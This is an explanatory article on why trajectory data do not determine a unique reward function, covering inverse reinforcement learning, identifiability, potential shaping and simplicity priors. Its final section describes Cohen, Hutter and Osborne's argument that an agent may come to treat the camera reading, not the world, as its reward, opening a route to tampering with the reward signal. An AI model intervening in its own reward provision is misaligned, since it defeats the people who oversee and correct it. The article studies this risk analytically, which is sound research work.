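# Reward identification from trajectory data: why behaviour does not determine a unique reward function

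## What is a reward function, and what does it mean to infer one?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, or to each thing it can do there. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total of these numbers over time. For some tasks the rule is easy to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. For other tasks, such as driving considerately, nobody knows quite what to write, so it is natural to try to infer the reward function instead. This means working backwards from a record of behaviour to the reward function behind it. Often several very different reward functions fit the same record equally well. Reward identification is the study of which reward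 functions fit and what else would be needed to tell them apart.

### Markov decision processes

Nearly all work on the subject uses one mathematical model of an agent acting over time, the Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five ingredients:

- a set of states *s*, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions *a*;
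- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function R;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The word "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Depending on the convention, a reward function assigns a number to a state, R(s), to an action in a state, R(s, a), or to a transition, R(s, a, s′). Averaging a transition reward over the possible next states gives a reward on actions. If an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome with reward 2 or an outcome with reward 0, its average reward is 1.

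A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. When an agent follows a policy for a while, the result is a trajectory: the states and actions in order, together with the rewards if someone recorded them. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the probability of a trajectory as a product. It begins with the probability of the first state, and every step then contributes

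π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′),

that is, the chance that the agent picks the action, the chance that the environment moves to the next state, and the chance of the reward *r* that follows. Where rewards involve no randomness, the last factor is 1 if the recorded reward agrees with the reward function and 0 if it does not.

The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards scaled down:

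G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value, and there may be several.

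A policy's regret is the value of the best possible policy minus that policy's value. Regret depends on the reward function, so the same policy can have zero regret under one reward function and high regret under another. This matters when we are unsure which reward function is the true one.

### A robot and three rooms

Most of what follows uses one small example. A robot starts in a hall with three doors. It picks one, enters the room behind it, receives that room's reward, and the episode ends. (Murphy calls a state that ends an episode a terminal state.) The left room gives a reward of 0 and the right room gives a reward of 1. The third room also has some reward, but the robot never opened its door in any of the recorded runs.

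This is a Markov decision process with four states, the hall and the three rooms, and three actions, each of which leads to its room with certainty. Each episode has only one reward, which comes immediately, so the return is the chosen room's reward and the discount factor has no effect. A policy that tosses a coin between left and right has value ½. Its regret depends on the third room's reward. If that reward is 0, the best policy is to go right, and the regret is ½. If it is 10, the regret is 9½.

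The third room is an unvisited state, meaning one that does not occur in the data. It is reachable, because the robot could have opened the door at any time. If somebody had bricked up the doorway before the first run, no sequence of actions would have led inside, and the room would have been unreachable as well as unvisited. More exploration in the same building can add an unvisited room to the data only if the room is reachable.

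### Two kinds of record

Suppose the robot goes right. If it is learning from experience, the log of that run has three entries: hall, right, and a reward of 1. Now suppose someone stands in the hall and watches a robot that already knows the building. The observer's log has only hall and right, because the observer cannot see the reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the data include the reward that followed each action. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the data are the states and actions of another agent, usually called the expert, and the task is to infer the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments, and pilots flying helicopters. These people presumably knew what they were trying to achieve, but the records of their decisions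 contain no rewards.

In the product formula for trajectories, the transition probabilities belong to the environment and do not depend on the rewards. When the record includes rewards, the reward function enters through the last factor, p(r | s, a, s′). The learner's own choices depend on what it has already seen, so they add no information beyond the recorded rewards. An expert's record lacks that last factor, so it can provide information about the reward function only through the policy, π(a | s), and only on the assumption that the expert's behaviour depends on its rewards in some definite way.

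The behavioural model is the observer's assumption about how the expert's rewards lead to its actions. The simplest model holds that the expert always acts optimally. Others let the expert make mistakes or choose with some randomness. The observer's conclusions depend on this choice of model, whereas a learner that receives its rewards directly doesn't need one. In the standard formulation, which Ramachandran and Amir use in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer knows the dynamics of the environment and has to infer only the rewards.

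Recorded rewards give no information about places the learner never went, whereas an expert's behaviour can leave the reward ambiguous even in places the expert visits constantly.

### Where the inverse problem came from, and why anyone wants the reward

Economists were the first to infer reward functions from behaviour, in a field they call dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices to choices made over time. The choices he studied included whether to replace a bus engine, and he aimed to recover the costs and benefits that would make the observed decisions sensible. In 1993, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a method that avoids solving the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward function.

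In machine learning, the usual starting points for inferring a reward function from behaviour are Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell had already observed in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer, even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

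Economists and IRL researchers both need to explain why people in the same recorded situation make different choices. Economists assume that each choice carries a small extra payoff that the chooser can see and the observer cannot. A popular approach to IRL assumes instead that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the standard versions of these two assumptions lead to exactly the same choice probabilities, so no amount of state and action data would be enough to tell which is right.

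An alternative to inferring a reward function is to copy the behaviour directly, which is known as imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Copying does not require assuming that the demonstrator is pursuing anything, and it may well be enough if the aim is to repeat a task under the same conditions. But some people want to know the reward function itself. Ng and Russell hoped to model how humans and animals learn, and Ramachandran and Amir mention preference elicitation, where the aim is to find out what someone wants.

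The other reason to infer a reward function is that it can transfer to new environments. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as a noisier response to the controls, can make a copied policy useless, because a policy specifies what to do but not why. The reward function still applies after the change, and an agent can use it to work out a new policy. Economists also want estimates that apply under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that past behaviour gave little direct evidence of how people would respond to lower ones. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what consumers wanted from their cars, then computed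 how the same consumers would respond to tax rates they had never faced.

The method also works at scale. Matt Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application.

However, the transfer argument works only for the true reward function, or for one that agrees with it where it matters. Rawat and Rust point out that two reward functions can imply identical behaviour in the environment where the data were gathered and different behaviour in a new one. Ambiguity about the reward can therefore do the most harm in new environments, which is where people most want to use it.

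### Bayes' rule and identification

Two ideas from statistics make "fits the data equally well" precise. One is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the relative credibility of two hypotheses. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to the other's before the data are observed, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's.

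Suppose a slot machine is either generous, paying out on 80 percent of pulls, or stingy, paying out on 40 percent, and the prior odds that it is generous are 1 to 4. Three pulls in a row pay out. Each payout is twice as probable on a generous machine, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the posterior odds that the machine is generous are 8 × ¼, or 2 to 1. If both kinds of machine paid out equally often, the likelihood ratio would be 1 after any number of pulls, and the odds would stay at 1 to 4. In general, when two hypotheses make the data equally likely, the data leave the prior odds between them unchanged.

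The other idea is identification. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for it in econometrics alone. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, call a quantity identified if different values of it always produce different probability distributions over the data. In Lewbel's version, as Ruggieri (2020) states it in *The Theory of Identification*, a quantity is identified if no other value is observationally equivalent to the true one. Reward functions are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to all data the source could produce, which means the likelihood ratio between any two of them is always 1.

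A failure of identification remains even with unlimited data of the same kind, whereas errors from having too little data can be fixed by collecting more. For example, an observer may easily guess wrong about the slot machine after only three pulls, but a thousand pulls would settle the question.

A quantity can also fall between identified and unidentified, as an example in the lecture slides *Partial Identification* shows. Someone wants to know the probability that a house would sell, but sees the outcome only for houses whose owners listed them. Suppose that 60 percent of owners did so, and half of those houses sold. The sale rate among listed houses is identified, at 50 percent. The rate for all houses is partially identified. Listed houses that sold make up 30 percent of the total, and anywhere from none to all of the unlisted 40 percent might have sold if listed, so the overall rate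 is between 30 and 70 percent. IRL researchers call the corresponding range of reward functions the "feasible set", which contains all those that fit the data equally well under the stated assumptions. The sale rate among unlisted houses is unidentified. It could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and records of another million listed houses would not narrow that range.

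## Why can observed rewards not settle the rewards of unvisited states?

Suppose the robot has visited only the left room, which gave a reward of 0, and the right room, which gave 1. Two people agree on these rewards, but one believes that the third room gives 0 and the other believes that it gives 10. Both beliefs fit the robot's log, so we can't tell from the log which is right. A short proof shows that in any Markov decision process, observed rewards can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only in unvisited states.

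### The likelihood of a record

Suppose rewards attach to actions in states, R(s, a). As before, the probability of the whole record is a product, with one term for the starting state and then terms for the action, the transition and the reward at each step. The learner may base each action on everything already in the log, not just on the present state. Only the reward terms, p(rₜ | R(sₜ, aₜ)), contain the reward function. If we multiply all the others together into a single number C, the likelihood becomes

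P(record | R) = C × p(r₀ | R(s₀, a₀)) × p(r₁ | R(s₁, a₁)) × …

This formula depends on R only through its values at the state-action pairs in the record, so changing R at any other pair leaves the likelihood the same. If rewards are deterministic, the likelihood is C for every reward function that matches the whole record and 0 for all others.

Now take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, that agree at every visited pair. They have the same likelihood, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes' rule gives

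P(R₁ | record) / P(R₂ | record) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

The posterior odds equal the prior odds. If rewards attach to transitions, the same argument works with visited transitions in place of visited pairs. It also works if the learner does not know the transition probabilities, as long as the two hypotheses being compared agree on them. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) treats both rewards and transitions as unknown. At each step, its update multiplies the learner's belief by the probability of the next state and reward, with no term for the probability of the action.

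The log does not change the odds between R₁ and R₂, so they end up equally probable only if they started that way. Suppose that, before any runs, a learner gives probability 0.18 to the function with 0 in the third room and 0.02 to the function with 10. The remaining 0.8 goes to functions that are wrong about the left or right room. Once the robot has visited both rooms, the log rules out those functions, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.9 and 0.1. Both are five times as high as before, so the odds are still 9 to 1.

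### More data from the same states

Every further trip to the right room multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) illustrates the general case with a small example. If the recorded behaviour covers every state except s₁, the data contain no information about the reward at s₁.

The familiar statistical result that the prior stops mattering with enough data does not apply here. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian methods, lists the conditions for one version of that result. One condition is that values of the unknown quantity away from the true one must fit the data worse, by an average amount per observation that stays above some fixed minimum. Rewards of 0 and 10 for the third room fit the data equally well, so the average gap is zero and the condition fails. If one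 learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 between these two reward functions and another with odds of 1 to 9, they will keep those odds for as long as the robot stays in the same two rooms. If rewards involve no randomness, a single visit to the third room would end the disagreement.

Dorfman and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to train an agent to search for a goal hidden somewhere on a semicircle. Their training data came from other agents, each of which had learned to reach its own goal, so each agent's log contained rewards only from around that goal. These logs fit a collection of tasks with one goal each as well as they fit a single task with rewards at all of those goals, and even infinite data of the same kind would not distinguish the two. The agent trained on these logs wrongly inferred that the goal was at the first point it reached on the semicircle. The researchers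 knew the reward functions of the training tasks, so they could take a trajectory from one task and fill in the rewards that another task would have given. This added the missing rewards for each task at the other tasks' goals, and the agent then learned to search.

### What the proof assumes about the learner's actions

C cancels only if it is the same under both reward functions. The probabilities of the starting state and the transitions are the same because they belong to the environment. The action probabilities are the same if they depend on the true reward function only through the history.

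This condition allows the learner to respond to its rewards. A robot that finds a reward of 1 in the right room may go right more often afterwards. Its behaviour then depends on the reward function, but only through rewards already in the log. Dorfman and colleagues make the same assumption when they analyse trajectories from a "fixed history dependent policy", which can depend on everything the agent has seen, but only on that.

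The condition fails if whoever chooses the actions knows something about the rewards that is not in the log. Suppose the robot's installer had looked inside the third room. If the reward there was 0, the installer programmed the robot to choose left or right with equal probability. If it was 10, the installer programmed the robot to choose the third door half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The left and right doors then each have probability ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. Ten trips that avoid the third door therefore favour the first case by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, although the robot has never entered the third room. Inverse reinforcement learning depends on this kind of evidence from an expert who knows the rewards.

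The proof applies to complete logs and to logs whose gaps are unrelated to the missing rewards. If a technician instead deletes every run with a reward above 5, the third room's absence from the log is evidence that it holds a large reward.

### Noisy rewards and missing rewards

Suppose each room gives its average reward plus a random error. The reward terms in the likelihood can then take values other than 0 and 1, and a single visit can't rule out a function that is slightly wrong about the right-hand room, so the learner has to average over many visits. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 visits will typically miss the true mean by about 0.1, and the average of 10,000 visits by about 0.01. The third room's mean still doesn't appear in the likelihood. Noise slows down learning about visited states, but the data still don't change the odds between two functions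 that agree on those states.

Visiting a state also does not settle its reward if nobody records that reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents that can see their rewards only some of the time. For example, a human supervisor who provides the rewards may go home. The task and its rewards stay the same, but the agent can no longer see the rewards. The paper treats two such problems as indistinguishable if every possible trajectory, including the rewards the agent sees, has the same probability in both. If the agent can never observe a certain reward, its mean could be anything within the permitted range, even if the agent earns that reward repeatedly.

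### When the record contains only totals

Some records contain only one reward number for a whole episode, such as the final score in a game. The likelihood then depends on the reward function only through each episode's total. Two reward functions that give every episode the same total but divide it differently among the steps have the same likelihood, so rewards can remain undetermined even in states that the agent has visited many times.

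Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much freedom is left when the learner knows the discounted total of every possible episode. They let rewards depend on transitions. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set this to 0 for starting states and for terminal states. The new reward function

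R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

then gives every episode the same total as the old one. This change, known as potential shaping, adds a credit for entering a state and a debit for leaving it. When we add up the discounted rewards, the credit for entering each state cancels the debit for leaving it one step later. Only the potentials at the two ends remain, and those are 0. (If an episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing.)

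Suppose the robot's building has a corridor between the hall and the left and right rooms, so that each episode takes two steps, and let γ = 0.9. Giving the corridor a potential of 1 has this effect:

| | Entering the corridor | Then the left room | Then the right room | Total, left | Total, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaped reward | 0.9 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

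The original function rewards the robot for reaching the right room. The shaped function rewards it for entering the corridor and penalises it for then going left. No record of total rewards can distinguish the two functions, but it can be determined from the totals that the right room is worth 1 more than the left.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that the totals leave no other freedom in the rewards, except that unreachable transitions can have any reward. Suppose two reward functions give every possible episode the same total, and consider one route to some state. If the functions differ on the route's reward, they must differ by an offsetting amount on the reward for whatever follows. The difference over the route does not depend on what the agent does afterwards, so the offsetting amount is the same for every continuation. It is therefore a single number for that state, which is the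 potential.

A real log usually contains only some of the possible episodes, so more reward functions fit it than the theorem describes. Shaping that leaves every episode's total reward unchanged also leaves the value of every policy unchanged, so an agent that stays in the same environment loses nothing by learning the shaped reward. But a wrong guess about the third room can reduce the agent's reward by 9 per episode, if that room holds 10 and the agent chooses the right-hand room, which holds 1.

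### Why learners generalise anyway

Learners form beliefs about places they have never visited, and these beliefs are often right. Someone who has found a coffee machine on nine floors of an office building will expect one on the tenth. Two small examples show that this is compatible with the proof.

The first example has one visited room and one unvisited room, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The learner's prior makes matching rewards more likely, with a probability of 0.4 for each matching pair and 0.1 for each mismatched pair. The learner then observes a reward of 1 in the visited room.

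| Visited room | Unvisited room | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The learner has generalised, since its belief that the unvisited room holds a 1 has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. But the observation only eliminated the functions that start with 0. It left the odds between the two surviving functions at 4 to 1, which the prior had set. Those odds might have come from many sources, including a general preference for rules with short descriptions.

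*The Bayesian Way* gives the general form of this example, using a definition from a 1979 paper by Dawid. Once we know the visited room's reward, the log adds nothing about the unvisited room. Belief about the unvisited room can still change, because the log provides information about the visited room and the prior links the two. Poirier's *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998) shows that a Bayesian analysis of an unidentified model is always possible if the prior is a genuine probability distribution over all the unknowns. However, there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data will leave the probabilities of some quantities unchanged. In the two-room example, one such quantity is whether the rooms match. The learner assigns this a probability of 80 percent both before and after seeing the log, whichever reward it finds.

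A second learner might expect the rooms to differ, assigning probability 0.1 to each matching pair of rewards and 0.4 to each mismatched pair. It also starts with a probability of 0.5 that the unvisited room has a reward of 1, but the same observation lowers that probability to 0.2. The two learners agreed about that room until they saw the evidence. Loh and Phelan (2016) find more generally that people with different priors who see identical data can disagree forever, and more strongly as the data accumulate. This happens when the data have fewer dimensions than the underlying model.

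Some assumptions are strong enough to remove the ambiguity altogether. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone do not. To do this in the two-room example, the prior would have to give mismatches zero probability.

### Rewards built from features

The second example assumes, as is common in practice, that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s), and the learner has to find the weights. Feature f₁ is 1 if the state contains a coin and 0 otherwise, and f₂ is 1 if the state is at the right-hand end of the level and 0 otherwise.

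Suppose the learner has found a reward of 3 for a coin in the middle of a level and a reward of 5 for a coin at the right-hand end. Then the coin's weight is w₁ = 3 and w₁ + w₂ = 5, so the weight of the right-hand end is w₂ = 2. The right-hand end without a coin is therefore worth 2, although the learner has never visited that state. In general, if an unvisited state's feature list is a linear combination of the lists for visited states, its reward is the same combination of their rewards. If the visited lists span all the others in this way, the data determine the reward everywhere.

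Now suppose that the coin is always at the right-hand end, as it was during training in an experiment with the video game CoinRun. Every visited state then has either both features or neither. If reaching the coin gives 10, the learner can infer only that w₁ + w₂ = 10. The weights could be 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, or 13 and −3. Adding any amount to w₁ and subtracting it from w₂ leaves every observed reward unchanged, but it changes the reward for a coin in the middle of a level. If a Bayesian learner started with the same bell-shaped prior around zero for each weight, its best estimate would be 5 for each. Its uncertainty about the difference between the weights would not change, however many coins it collected.

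Even when the feature vectors of the visited states span that of the unvisited state, the conclusion depends on the assumption that rewards add up. If a coin at the end of the level carries a bonus that neither feature has alone, the answer of 2 is wrong, and the learner cannot detect the error from the two rewards it observed.

### A neural network in a half-monitored room

Neural networks also generalise, but without a stated prior or a short list of features, so it is harder to predict how they will do so. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this generalisation with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for watering the floor. It could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. A network learned to predict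 rewards from that half, and the robot used the predictions everywhere.

The robot did about equally well in both halves. This problem is unsolvable in the formal theory, because the visible rewards fit both a world where the robot should water plants on the right and one where it should not, and no single policy is best in both. The robot succeeded because the right half worked like the left, and the network happened to handle both the same way.

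The researchers then put cacti in the right half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. The robot never observed this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants. It could tell them apart, since ordinary plants had the code [1, 1, 0] and cacti had [0, 1, 1], but nothing in the left half indicated how that difference affected the reward.

In a further experiment, the robot could see the rewards for both plants and cacti, and the right half also contained new plants with five other codes. The robot never watered the plants coded [0, 0, 1] or [1, 0, 1]. It watered those coded [1, 0, 0] about four times per episode on average, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the left half, though this figure varied widely between training runs. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated [1, 0, 0] as a kind of super-plant because it is the exact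 opposite of the cactus code. The visible rewards did not support any of this behaviour. Even if the researchers had told the robot that rewards were a weighted sum of the three digits, the rewards for plants and cacti would have given only two equations for three weights, and would have left the reward for watering each of the five new plants undetermined.

When a system learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another with very different reachable states, Skalse and colleagues expect the learned rewards in the second environment to depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. This bias is the algorithm's built-in tendency to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.

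## How does a simplicity prior decide what the learner does in unvisited states?

The inductive bias of a neural network is not written down explicitly, so it is hard to tell in advance what the network will predict about states it has not visited. Theorists have studied a learner whose bias is given by one formula, a simplicity prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. Evidence can outweigh this preference for short descriptions in visited states, but the learner has no evidence about unvisited states, so we can calculate what it will do there from the description lengths.

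### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed general-purpose computer. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) contrasts a long row of zeros, which a short program can print, with a random string, which has no description shorter than itself.

A program can also compute a reward function, so reward functions have a complexity too. The universal prior gives each one a weight of

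2^(−K).

A function with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description gets half that. Each weight is the chance of producing the function's shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this prior as a combination of Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, and a principle credited to Epicurus, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence. The universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, but gives complicated ones little.

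A preference for short descriptions makes the learner generalise, because a short rule usually covers more cases than the learner has seen. The rule "1 in the right-hand room and 0 everywhere else" assigns 0 to the third room without mentioning it. A reward function that puts 10 in the third room needs an extra clause, which adds bits to its description. No algorithm can compute K for every object, so practical learners have to approximate it. The lengths in the following example are invented.

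### What the robot does about the third room

Suppose the reward function with 0 in the third room takes 8 bits to describe and the one with 10 takes 12. The prior odds are 2⁻⁸ to 2⁻¹², or 16 to 1. The robot's log contains nothing about the third room, so the odds stay at 16 to 1. If these are the only two functions that fit the log, their probabilities are 16/17 and 1/17, and the expected reward in the third room is

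(16/17) × 0 + (1/17) × 10 = 10/17 ≈ 0.59.

The right-hand room gives 1 for certain, so the robot goes right.

Now suppose that the rival function assigns a reward of 20 to the third room and still takes 12 bits. The expected reward is 20/17, or about 1.18, so the robot opens the third door. The probability that the room gives nothing is the same as before, but the possible reward is now large enough to make opening the door worthwhile. In general, if the rival's description is *d* bits longer and its reward is *r*, the robot opens the door when *r* is greater than 2^d + 1, which is 17 for a difference of 4 bits.

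Some learners act on the most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. Such a learner goes right in both cases, and it would still go right if the rival hypothesis assigned a reward of a million to the third room, because it ignores every hypothesis except the most probable one. Averaging yields more reward in expectation if the prior is sound, but it makes the learner sensitive to improbable hypotheses with large rewards.

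### A different description language

The length of a description depends on the language. Suppose another language has a short word for something the rival function needs, so that the rival with a reward of 10 takes 7 bits instead of 12. The rival is now the simpler of the two, with odds of 2 to 1 in its favour. The third room's expected reward rises to 6.67, and both kinds of learner open the door.

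The averaging learner is more sensitive to the change of language. If the new language saves a single bit, the odds fall from 16:1 to 8:1, which is enough to raise the expected reward above 1.

| Rival's reward in the third room | Rival's length (the other function takes 8 bits) | Expected reward | Averaging learner | Likeliest-hypothesis learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 bits | 0.59 | Right-hand room | Right-hand room |
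| 20 | 12 bits | 1.18 | Third room | Right-hand room |
| 10 | 11 bits | 1.11 | Third room | Right-hand room |
| 10 | 7 bits | 6.67 | Third room | Third room |

The robot's log is the same in every row. Even an ordinary language can change the decision. If the doors are numbered 0 (left), 1 (right) and 2, then "the reward is the number on the door" is a short rule that fits the log perfectly and assigns a reward of 2 to the third room. It is shorter than "only the right-hand room gives a reward" if the language makes it easier to refer to door numbers than to single out one room.

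There is a theorem that limits how much the choice of language can matter. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits it to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who found it independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in B that runs programs written in A. Putting the interpreter in front of a description in A gives a description in B that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object.

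Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates from reasonable languages to agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". That is precise enough for a novel, whose complexity runs to millions of bits, but the robot's two hypotheses differed by only 4 bits. Shifting the gap between two hypotheses by 100 bits changes their odds by a factor of about 10³⁰. The theorem allows a shift of up to 2*c*, because one description can get longer while the other gets shorter.

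### Why experience may never correct the prior

The constant is harmless when predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the problem for which Solomonoff designed the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the sequence follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the rule's complexity. A learner with an unsuitable language makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, and each mistake is evidence against the hypotheses that led to it.

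An agent that chooses its own actions has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI applies the universal prior to all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward across them. It learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of other actions. If its prior makes it wrongly avoid a door, it gets no evidence about the room behind it and may never correct the mistake.

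Planning ahead gives an agent some reason to check an unvisited state. In the original example, with a possible reward of 10 and odds of 16 to 1 against it, the robot goes right if it has only one episode. If it has two, going right twice earns 2. If it tries the third door first, it has a 1/17 chance of finding 10 and collecting it twice. Otherwise it gets 0 and then 1 from the right-hand room. The expected total from trying the third door first is (20 + 16)/17, or about 2.12, which is slightly more than the 2 from going right twice.

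Leike and Hutter show that a sufficiently bad prior can remove this reason. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They construct a universal prior that gives this environment a very large weight. While the agent follows the policy, this environment predicts the same observations and rewards as the normal mixture of environments, so the odds between the two never change.

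Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the punishing environment has ten times the weight of all other environments combined, so its probability is 10/11. Even if a deviation earned the maximum reward in every other environment, its expected reward would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. A robot that expects 0.2 per step from its routine will therefore never try anything else, even if the next room gives a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still gives every computable environment a positive weight, as a universal prior must.

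They also describe a prior that makes an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent between all policies. The prior is based on a computer that uses the beginning of each program as a random key to scramble the agent's actions, so no action is better than any other when averaged over all keys.

Ruling out contrived languages that nobody would choose would require a definition of a natural one, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody is close to finding one. They do call the second construction unnatural, since it works only if every program is longer than the agent's lifetime. But two ordinary languages could easily differ by one bit, which was enough to flip the robot's decision. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* called the universal prior "completely objective", but Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" because its behaviour depends on the choice of machine.

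A better remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior alone would lead it to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A robot that drew a hypothesis this way every episode would act on the 1-in-17 hypothesis about once every 17 episodes, and its first visit to the third room would show which hypothesis is true. This works only for rooms the robot can reach, and only if looking inside does no lasting harm.

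### Why rewards must have a limit

The decision rule for the third room has a further problem, which is that a few more bits can describe a much larger reward. If "10" takes 12 bits, then "10 to the power of a billion" may take only a few dozen more. The extra bits divide the probability by perhaps a trillion, but the reward has a billion digits. A hypothesis with that reward would dominate the average until one with an even larger reward displaced it.

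De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that the average is then undefined. The agent in the proof has tried some inputs to an unknown environment and is considering a new one. It gives some probability to every computable environment that matches its observations. Among these, de Blanc finds a sequence whose payoffs for the new input grow faster than any computable function. The probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate, so infinitely many terms in the average have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum does not converge. For computable utility functions, expected utilities exist only if the function is bounded above and below.

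In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers other ways to make expected utility converge, such as excluding some computable environments, but suggests that limiting utility may be the simplest. Leike and Hutter accordingly keep all rewards between 0 and 1.

A limit makes the average well defined, but its size is another choice that can affect behaviour in unvisited states. If the robot has only one episode and the difference is 4 bits, it will not open the third door with a limit of 15, but it might with a limit of 20.

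### Does the reward track the world or the signal?

A reward reaches an agent through some physical process, such as a camera, a wire or a person at a keyboard. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent therefore can't tell from ordinary training whether its reward tracks the state of the world or the signal that conveys it.

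Their main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The magic is there to set aside the problem of measuring such a thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives this number as its reward. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses that the agent could form:

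- the distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box;
- the proximal model, in which the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Suppose a box displays a number, a camera reads it, and the learner receives the reading as its reward. Two hypotheses are that the reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every reward in the log, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The hypotheses disagree only about unvisited states, such as one where somebody holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens.

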